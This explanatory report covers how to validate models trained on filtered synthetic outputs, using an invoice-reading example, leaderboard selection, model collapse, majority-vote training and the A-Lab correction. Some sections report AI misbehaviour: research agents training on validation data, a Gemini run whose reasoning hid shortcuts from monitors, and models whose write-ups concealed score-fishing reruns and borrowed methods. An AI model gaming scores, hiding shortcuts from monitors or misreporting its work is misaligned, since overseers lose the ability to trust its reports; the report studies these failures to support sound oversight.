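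Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had automated research agents based on Claude repeatedly edit training code, train a model and check its validation score. On all eight tasks, the validation score stayed close to the score on a holdout set that the agents never saw. The agents did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far.

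The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this. They gave a new agent a description of each training method, at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The agent had the training data but no access to the validation set. It failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of those checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The invoice company could try the same with a suspiciously good model, although a failure might only mean the description left out something important.

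### Publishing only the best run

Readers of a published score usually can't tell how many attempts came before it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

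The team submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could affect the ratings. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so a gap of this size is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap could reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck.

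Private testing can also supply training data, because developers who host their own models see the questions that users ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training set from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend permanently publishing the score of every version tested and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

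Yang and Chen assume that readers don't know how many hidden attempts a developer made. They calculate how many there could have been before a published lead no longer counted as statistical evidence that the developer's models are better. That number depends on how similar the hidden versions are. In their examples, choosing the best of 27 related versions raised the required lead by as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, however, hidden attempts were rarely the main problem, because 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically clear even if each developer had made only one attempt.

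### Tuning and final testing

Retraining a model many times is normal. Engineers can try hundreds of settings, data mixtures and seeds, as long as they choose among them using validation data and don't report the best validation score as the model's accuracy. Running the same settings with several seeds is also good practice when the team reports all the results, because they show how much performance varies from seed to seed.

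The problem begins when the final test influences which model the team keeps. Engineers can freely repeat a run that crashes before producing a score. If they repeat a run because its test score was low, that counts as another attempt at the test, even if they change only the seed. If they read the test invoices that the model got wrong and add similar ones to the training data, the test can no longer fairly measure the next model, because that model will have been built to do well on those invoices.

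The names of data sets can hide this distinction. ImageNet's official test labels are not public, so researchers commonly report results on the validation images. Some of them have also used those images to choose their models. Fregonara and colleagues point to published code that labels these images the "test" set.

### A procedure for accepting the model

The company can keep tuning and testing apart with these steps:

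1. Before training, set aside a sealed test set and have someone outside the engineering team hold it.
2. Write down the pass mark, the number of attempts and what counts as an attempt. With 500 invoices, a pass mark of 84% keeps the chance of passing an 80% model below 5% over three attempts. Twenty attempts would require 85%.
3. Tune the model on validation data only, and submit one chosen candidate at a time.
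4. Tell the engineers only whether the candidate passed.
5. Record the seed, settings, data and score of every submission, and report all of them with the final result.
6. After a pass, or when the attempts run out, retire the test set and let the engineers use it as validation data.
7. Make the final release decision on fresh invoices, collected and labelled after the team has fixed the model, and test the model on them once.

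The higher pass marks in step 2 make good models more likely to fail. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would reach 83% on a test of 500 invoices about 90% of the time, but would reach 85% only about half the time. A larger test set reduces this problem. A lower pass mark would too, but it would let more weak models through.

Testing on fresh invoices protects the company even if luck played a part in the earlier pass. A model with a true accuracy of 80% that reached 83% on one of 20 attempts would still have only a 5% chance of reaching 83% on 500 new invoices. The limit on attempts must also cover these final tests. If the company collected another fresh set after every failure, the model could eventually pass by luck, just as a bad batch can when its audit sample is redrawn until it passes.

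## Training on accepted outputs round after round

Each invoice reader's mistakes affect the data used to train the next one, so a fault too small to matter in one round can become serious after ten.

### Model collapse and discarded data

In the best-known demonstration of model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models only on their predecessors' unfiltered outputs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outputs drifted away from the original data and lost variety.

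Chance alone can cause part of this loss. Suppose a model writes artificial invoices, and 3 of the 300 real ones it learned from are in Swiss francs. Even if each new model copies the proportions in its training data exactly, there is a 5% chance that the next 300 invoices include none in francs. After ten rounds, the chance that francs have disappeared is about 60%. They can't return, because the training data for later models doesn't include them. The invoice reader is less exposed to this problem, because its scans are real and only the readings come from a model.

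Collapse of this kind depends on discarding the real data. Suppose a model does nothing but estimate an average. It makes its first estimate from *n* real measurements, and each later estimate uses *n* values generated around the previous one. Every round adds a fresh error of the same size, so by the fortieth estimate the expected squared error is 40 times that of the first. If the team instead keeps all earlier data and adds the new values to it, the error from round *k* moves the average by only 1/*k* of its size. The expected squared error, relative to the first estimate, is then

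1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²

which never exceeds about 1.65.

Research on larger models has produced similar results. Yi and colleagues review several studies that found errors stay bounded when data accumulates, and others that found training remains stable when each round includes a fixed set of real data. But one of the studies found that performance declines without enough fresh real data, and another found that even a small share of synthetic data can do harm.

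Keeping real data limits the damage but gives later models no new information. A checker can add new information because its decisions reflect knowledge that the generator may lack.

### How good the checker has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) worked out when an imperfect checker is good enough in a simple case. A generator gives each example one of two labels, a checker keeps some of the examples, and a simple classifier trains on those. With unlimited data, the classifier reaches the best possible accuracy if the generator's share of wrong labels is below

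breakdown point = *T* / (*T* + *F*)

where *T* and *F* are the checker's true and false acceptance rates. Above that point, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. The condition is the same as requiring a precision above 50%, so that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the accepted data.

The sum check has a breakdown point of 0.95/1.05, or about 90%. The invoice reader gets 69% of all its readings wrong, which is below this limit, but on poor scans it gets 98% wrong, which is above it. The formula is only a rough guide here, because a reading can be wrong in many ways. Yi and colleagues also point out that the theory treats wrong labels as random noise. If the reader always makes the same mistake on one supplier's invoices, correct readings of other suppliers' invoices may not undo it.

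Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small network, similar to a language model, that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard calculation in linear algebra. They trained one network, the generator, on 200,000 correct examples, then trained new models on its predictions. A model trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that kept every correct prediction and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million accepted examples, the new model outperformed the generator once the checker rejected a little under half of the wrong predictions.

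A second experiment, on news summaries written by Llama-2, shows that a stronger model is not always a better checker. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 itself gave the highest probability produced a model that beat the generator. Training on those selected by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as training on a random selection. The breakdown point, adapted to graded scores, predicted this ranking before any training. A team can therefore compare possible checkers on a labelled sample before training on the data they select.

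In each of these experiments, Feng and colleagues filtered and retrained once. A filter that helps in one round may not keep helping.

### Converging on the checker's belief

Yi and colleagues studied repeated filtering in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a learned weight and adding the results. The checker has its own estimate of the weights, which need not be right. The loop runs as follows:

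1. Fit the weights to a set of real data.
2. Use them to generate new data, with random noise added.
3. Keep a data point if its value is close enough to what the checker's own weights predict.
4. Fit new weights to the accepted points alone, discarding all earlier data.
5. Return to step 2.

The checker's *bias* is the distance between its estimate and the true weights. Its *selectivity* is higher when a value must lie closer to the checker's prediction to pass.

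In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error that the first model picked up from a small real data set, but it also shifts the weights towards the checker's estimate. The new model is better if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias, which requires a fairly accurate checker and enough accepted data.

Over many rounds, the shift accumulates. If the generator's values scatter around 8 and the checker accepts values near 11, the accepted values average more than 8. The next model starts from that higher average, and the filter moves it up again. Yi and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, the expected squared distance between the model and the checker's estimate after *k* rounds is at most

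ρ^(2*k*) × (starting squared distance) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges to the checker's estimate. Selectivity changes the speed but not the destination.

Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, and each round closes half the remaining distance:

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth |
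|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| After many rounds | 11 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, although the checker never changes. It still ends better than it started, but its error is four times that of round 2. A more biased checker could leave the model worse than it began, while with an unbiased one the model would converge to the truth.

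The theorem assumes that the true weights lie within the checker's tolerance, so a checker that would accept the right answer can still move the model away from it if the answers it accepts are centred elsewhere.

Adding real data to every round would weaken the pull. In the example, if half of each round's data were real and averaged the true value of 10, the model would settle at about 10.33 instead of 11.

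Yi and colleagues then ran the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images, had it produce new ones, and used a second network as a checker to score how real each one looked. They kept the top 10% for each digit, so that easy digits could not crowd out hard ones, and retrained the generator on those. They repeated this for 40 rounds. Quality rose quickly in the first 15 rounds and then levelled off, whereas without the checker the images degraded badly. The best model scored 21.2 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones as a group (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

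The checker had trained on all 60,000 real images, and its decisions passed some of that information to the generator, so the quality did not come from 500 images alone. With checkers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped earlier and sometimes reversed. The results also differed by measure. On a second measure, which includes how well the model reconstructs real images, performance levelled off and could get worse after about ten rounds.

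The invoice company's sum check treats any reading that doesn't add up as wrong. After many rounds of training on the check's decisions, a reader would tend to produce readings that add up, even for discounted invoices where the correct reading does not.

### Self-checking over many rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They show that errors grow exponentially when a model is trained repeatedly without enough real data, but that filtering the model's outputs by its own confidence can prevent collapse without any outside check.

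This is compatible with the result of Yi and colleagues, because preventing collapse is a weaker goal than producing correct outputs. A confidence filter can keep training stable by discarding erratic outputs, but it can't correct a confident mistake without an outside source of knowledge. In the eigenvalue experiment, confidence did not help select correct answers. For 60% of matrices, at least one of the generator's 50 leading candidates was correct to within 1%, but the candidate the model rated most probable was correct for only 19%, slightly fewer than when the model produced a single answer.

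Confidence worked better for the news summaries than for the eigenvalues. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the model chose which articles to learn from, out of a larger collection than it had trained on, so the articles themselves added new information. In the eigenvalue task, it had to choose the best answer to a fixed question.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, have a model write its own questions from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model must reach the same answer in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question. The pipeline also drops questions that the model already answers consistently, because it would learn little from them. A copy of the model is given the proposed answer as a hint, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without the hint. The copy is a running average of the model's recent versions, so one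 bad batch changes it only slightly.

This raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model by 10.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The outside answer key makes the gain good evidence of improvement but, as with Lee and Liang's self-checks, the gain does not show how many accepted answers were wrong.

### Training on majority votes

Another way to train without reference answers is to have the model answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that match it. Each round makes that answer more common, whether or not it is right.

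Suppose 60% of a model's attempts give one answer and 40% another, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. Its share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. This makes the model more reliable on that question if the majority answer is correct, but otherwise the correct answer becomes so rare that the model may never produce it again.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call the second outcome "false-popular mode collapse" in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and find that wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions. To counter this, they turn each solution into a short program, run it, and give extra votes to solutions whose answer the program confirms. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8% with this method. On the easier MATH-500, the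 gain was 1.6 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

Ordinary voting can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three problem collections, voting over 32 attempts per question. At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on tests outside its training data. On two of the collections, training on the voted answers worked as well as training on true answers.

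On the third and hardest collection, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on one of the easier collections when training went on for longer.

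Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They used a small set of problems with true answers to decide when to stop. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to stop close to the peak.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which substantially delayed the collapse.

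*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. It compares training on answers chosen by vote with training on true answers for the AIME 2024 problems. Agreement among attempts rose much faster with votes, but accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its ceiling, having risen from 7.5% to 22%. Training on the true answers gave 63%, which is an upper limit rather than a fair target because the model was learning the answers to its own test.

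### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on majority answers improves the model at first, even though many of those answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because each training step combines the changes from hundreds of questions into a single update to the model's weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

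They split the update from majority votes into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection

*Shrinkage*, β, is the share of the true-label update that is lost. It slows learning without changing its direction. *Misdirection* is the part of the actual update at right angles to the true-label update, which moves the model in a different direction.

Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. Unrelated errors partly cancel, like steps in random directions. A hundred such steps typically end about ten steps from the start, and the total error likewise grows with the square root of the number of questions. Correct labels share a direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to the number of questions and outgrows unrelated errors in a large batch. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't help.

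Random flips show the harmless case. Suppose each reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and chance reverses a share ε of them. A reward *r* then averages

(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*

The constant ε has no effect, because this kind of training compares each attempt with the average for its question. Reversing rewards only multiplies the update by 1 − 2ε, so when 30% of rewards are reversed, the update still points in the right direction but is 40% as large.

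Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping true rewards for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, either at random or by a rule that reversed the rewards for the longest correct attempts and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update aligned with the update from the true rewards, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training moves the model in the wrong direction.

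| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error. The 30% random figure has no confidence interval because the updates were too noisy to give a reliable one, but it agrees with the calculation. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts and had an alignment of 0.997. Its errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward.

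An invoice reader could make either kind of error. Random misreadings of smudged digits would largely cancel, but errors would add up if the reader took the delivery date for the invoice date on every invoice that shows both. An audit should therefore record the type of each error as well as the total, since the same mistake in 5% of readings can do more damage than unrelated mistakes in 20%. The calculation applies to reinforcement learning, where rejected attempts also affect the update, so it is less certain to hold for a pipeline that trains only on accepted outputs.

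Training on votes and training on true labels gave different results, even though the two were well aligned at each step. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the majority answer from 64 attempts was correct on MATH-500. After 20 training steps, this had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Single attempts improved by similar amounts, 24 points with votes and 26 with true labels, so voting mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would.

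These results can be compatible with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. The training runs of Wilson and colleagues covered about 5,000 questions, while the collapse began after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. The models and settings differed, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but the shorter runs may have ended too early to show a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also used 16 questions per step instead of 256, so errors had less chance to cancel within a step. A model that gives the same answer to every question is an extreme case of errors that follow a shared rule.

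The two teams disagree about fixed labels from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that these labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but that training on them reproduced much less of the update that true labels would produce. Shafayat and colleagues found that they worked about as well as fresh votes and were more stable. Fixed labels may be the safer choice for a long training run, since the model can't change them by agreeing with itself.

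### When training spoils the check

Repeated training against a gameable check makes its verdicts less informative, because the model adapts to whatever passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from one of Google's own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Engineers often read that reasoning to find out whether a model has cheated. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

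If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was a small run and not part of a released model.

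Filtering creates similar pressure, even without an explicit reward. An invoice-reading model trained on readings that pass the sum check may learn to change an amount so that the items add up. The company therefore needs at least one measure, such as an audit against the paper invoices, that never affects which readings it accepts or how it trains the model. If it later adds that measure to the acceptance rule, it needs a different one for monitoring.

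### What to track each round

The company should take the same five measurements every round:

- **Acceptance rate:** the share of first attempts that the checker accepts, on the same mix of clean and poor scans.
- **Agreement:** how often repeated readings of an invoice match, and how often two checkers give the same verdict.
- **Accuracy on sealed items:** the share of sealed test invoices that the reader gets right, with clean and poor scans reported separately.
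- **Variety:** the share of each currency, layout and supplier in the accepted data, compared with the company's real invoices rather than with the previous round.
- **Share of real data:** the proportion of training examples with labels from people or another outside source.

Acceptance rate and accuracy are most useful together. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 36% to 60%. If the sum check still accepts 95% of correct readings and 10% of wrong ones, the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the reader's accuracy at (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 59%. If accuracy on the sealed invoices is still 31%, the check's error rates must have changed on the new readings. If it still accepts 95% of correct readings, it would now be accepting 44% of wrong ones, and about half of the accepted readings would be wrong.

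The share of real data can fall even when the company discards nothing. Suppose it starts with 500 invoices labelled by people and adds 364 accepted readings each round. After ten rounds, the human-labelled invoices would make up 12% of the data. If precision stayed at 81%, the data would also contain about 690 wrong readings, more than the 500 human labels. The company can slow this decline by labelling more invoices each round or by giving the human-labelled ones extra weight in training.

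Small changes in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose two successive readers are tested on the same 500 sealed invoices, and exactly one of them is right in 10% of cases. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points. If the company stops the loop after any drop of 4 points or more, it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm over ten rounds. It should also compare each reader with the best earlier one, because a loss of 1 point per round would never trigger the rule if only successive readers were compared. Each comparison counts towards the limit on uses of the sealed set.

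Some patterns should stop the loop:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises while sealed accuracy stays flat or falls | The reader has learned to pass the check | Audit the accepted readings and strengthen the check |
| Agreement nears its ceiling while accuracy stays flat | Training is reinforcing popular answers | Return to an earlier reader and use outside labels |
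| Many different invoices get the same answer | The reader is collapsing | Stop at once and discard the round |
| Rare currencies or layouts disappear from the accepted data | The filter or chance has removed them | Add real examples before training again |
| Accuracy rises for several rounds and then falls | The checker's bias now outweighs its benefit | Go back to the best round and improve the checker |
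| Warnings from a monitor fall while audits find as many errors | Training has affected the monitor | Remove the monitor from training and find another |

If accuracy levels off without falling, more rounds with the same checker may do no immediate harm, but they are unlikely to help. The company would gain more from spending the money on fresh labels or a better check.

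## Independent checking, records and the rules that require them

Warning signs in the loop are useful only if someone has the authority to stop it. The engineers who built the invoice reader are poorly suited to that role because they want the round to finish, and a wrong reading that fits their assumptions will look right to them.

### Who can stop a batch

The company can make checking independent by giving the main decisions to people who did not build the generator and whose pay does not depend on how many readings pass. One of them, the *data owner*, writes the acceptance rule, approves every change to it and holds the sealed test invoices. Engineers can propose changes, since they often know the failures best, but can't put them into effect. A reviewer in the finance department, who has the paper invoices, judges the audit samples.

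The data owner also needs the power to block a batch. If objections only go into a report, a team with a deadline can carry on despite them. A safer setup prevents the training program from loading a batch without the data owner's approval. A manager outside the engineering team can overrule the data owner, but has to give reasons in writing.

Blocking a whole batch because of one doubtful group of readings would be wasteful, so the company also needs a quarantine. Anyone, including an engineer, can put readings into it, but only the data owner can take them out. Each entry needs a reason and a deadline. Without a deadline, quarantined readings pile up, and a team that is short of data will eventually be tempted to use them.

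A company with four engineers can't afford a separate department for independent checking, but it could have two teams hold each other's sealed test items, or pay an accountant to judge a hundred invoices every few months.

### Records that don't rely on the generator's account

Reviewers need to know how an output was produced, and the generator's own summary is weak evidence of that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a technique human researchers had described in a recent paper, which neither model had seen.

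Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable's technique brought no improvement. The models' write-ups made these results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, much as a team might retrain a model until it passes a test. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them.

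The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms did little, and the write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. A reviewer checking the write-ups sentence by sentence might therefore have found nothing wrong. Epoch found the problems by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts and results. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training, and did not mention this either. The test covered one task and a handful of models, so it can't show how common such write-ups are.

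A training pipeline should therefore write its own record of each item at the time, in a place the generator can't edit. For one invoice reading, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Scan 20417, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Find the paper invoice and detect a changed scan |
| Generator | Reader 3, with its instructions and settings | Find everything one model produced |
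| Attempt | 1 of 1 | Examine late acceptances separately |
| Checker and rule | Sum check 1.3, acceptance rule 5 | Find everything a faulty checker accepted |
| Verdict | Accepted; items add up to €412.50, total is €412.90 | Judge the reading again without running the generator |
| Human label | Wrong total; reviewer B, 3 June | Recalculate the checker's error rates |
| Uses | Data release 7, reader 4 | Find the models that learned from it |

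Rejected readings need records too, because audits and the retry limit rely on them. The last field is easy to forget because engineers can't fill it in until they assemble a training set.

### Withdrawing a bad batch

The check should not have accepted the reading in that example, because the items and the total differ by 40 cents. Suppose that in its third round, the company runs reader 3 once on 1,000 new invoices. For simplicity, the invoices have the usual mix of scans and reader 3 is as accurate as the first reader. After 400 invoices, an engineer installs version 1.3 of the sum check, which should allow a rounding difference of one cent but allows one euro because of a typing error. The check still accepts 95% of correct readings, but many readings with misread cents now pass too, and its false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 30%.

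The share of readings accepted rises from 36% to 50%, which looks like progress. Engineers train reader 4 on the batch and start using it for the fourth round. The finance reviewer then judges 50 accepted readings from each version of the check and finds 9 wrong from version 1.2 and 21 wrong from version 1.3. If the error rate were still 19%, there would be less than a 0.1% chance of finding 21 or more. The withdrawal then goes as follows:

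1. The data owner blocks further training on the third round's data, and the company puts reader 3 back into service.
2. The data owner searches the records for readings that version 1.3 accepted and finds 301. The 145 readings that version 1.2 accepted can stay.
3. The 301 readings go into quarantine with a note of the reason. Nobody deletes them, because most are correct.
4. An engineer corrects the limit in version 1.4. Before approving it, the data owner runs it on labelled readings from earlier audits and on some new ones with deliberately altered cents.
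5. Version 1.4 judges the 301 readings again, and those that pass return to the data set.
6. The data owner uses the records to trace where the 301 readings went. They are in data release 7, which trained reader 4, which has since produced readings for the fourth round. Those readings go into quarantine as well.
7. Engineers retrain reader 4 on the corrected data, from the checkpoint they used the first time. Removing readings from the data set does not change a model that has already learned from them.
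8. The data owner tests the new reader on the sealed invoices and counts this as one of the permitted uses. The company also warns anyone who received release 7 or paid an invoice on the strength of a withdrawn reading.

The expected result of step 5 is:

| | Readings | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by version 1.3 | 301 | 177 | 124 |
| Accepted again by version 1.4 | 218 | 177 | 41 |
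| Rejected by version 1.4 | 83 | 0 | 83 |

The 41 wrong readings that return are the sum check's ordinary errors. Withdrawing the batch repairs only the new fault, which brings precision from 59% back to 81%. If the records had not included the checker's version, the company would have had to withdraw all 446 accepted readings or guess from the dates which ones to withdraw.

The fourth-round readings may be correct even though a flawed model produced them. The company can restore them if they pass version 1.4 and a fresh audit finds the usual precision. A smaller fault may not require retraining. If three bad readings had reached a data set of 100,000, for example, the company could reasonably keep the model, provided it passed the sealed test and the data owner recorded the exception.

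### The A-Lab compounds

Science has a slower way of withdrawing results, in which outside researchers re-examine a published claim and the journal prints a correction. This took more than two years for A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets had been predicted to be stable or nearly so, according to a database of calculated structures.

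The laboratory's checker was software that interpreted X-ray measurements. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, and the resulting pattern of peaks works somewhat like a fingerprint. The software handled each sample in four steps, which Szymanski and colleagues set out in their methods:

1. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds containing the target's elements. The laboratory had no measured pattern for the target, so the team simulated one from its calculated structure.
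2. The network judged the sample's pattern 100 times, each time with a random half of certain connections switched off. The most frequent answer won, and its share of the votes served as the confidence.
3. A second program tested that answer by *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. This also gives an estimate of how much of the sample each compound makes up.
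4. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped. Otherwise it tried another recipe, until it ran out of recipes.

The 100 votes came from one network trained on one set of patterns, so they were bound to share errors. A-Lab also tried about six recipes per target on average, and each gave the software another chance to accept a wrong product. A-Lab recorded the reactions it had observed and used that data to skip experiments whose outcome it could infer, so a misidentified product could affect later choices.

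Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious doubts soon after publication. With Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others, he then re-examined the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as claimed full successes:

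| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted order, while a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A very poor fit between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| A fit to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. For example, the predicted version of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regular positions. In a well-known family of mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the two metals occupy the same positions at random. The predicted version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's measurement lacked it.

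For another target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the new ordered version and the known disordered version have almost identical X-ray patterns. A match would be about equally likely with either version, so it is hardly any evidence that the new one was made.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he published additional data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, said the approach was worthy of high-level publication but that, for now, a knowledgeable person had to determine what the laboratory had made.

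The formal correction came in 2026. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. Reviewers for the journal assessed this new analysis. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", and its main figures have changed:

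| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The 36 compounds counted by the critics, Leeman and colleagues, differ from the 36 in the correction. Leeman and colleagues included two that A-Lab's staff made by regrinding and reheating samples, and counted separately seven that made up less than half of their samples. The two teams also applied different acceptance rules. The corrected paper counts a target as made whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues were testing the claim that the materials were new, which a disordered version that chemists already know does not support. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as making a target, which the A-Lab team should have defined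 before the experiments began.

Szymanski and colleagues found that the X-ray patterns of all 36 confirmed compounds fit satisfactorily only if the target is present, but Leeman and colleagues could explain several of the patterns with known compounds alone. The disagreement remains, and each analysis has a weakness. Szymanski and colleagues were checking their own results, and Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and do not call their fits definitive. Another kind of measurement, such as electron microscopy, would be better evidence than a third fit to the same patterns.

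The journal's original reviewers were independent of the laboratory and still let the claim through, so independence alone was not enough. An error can also remain in some places after a correction. On the PubMed Central archive, a one-line summary below the corrected abstract still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### What formal rules require

US bank supervisors have long treated independent review as part of good practice. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, applied to banks of any size supervised by the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which the consultancy iason summarises as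 independent expert review with enough authority to influence changes to a model. Banks also remain responsible for checking models they buy.

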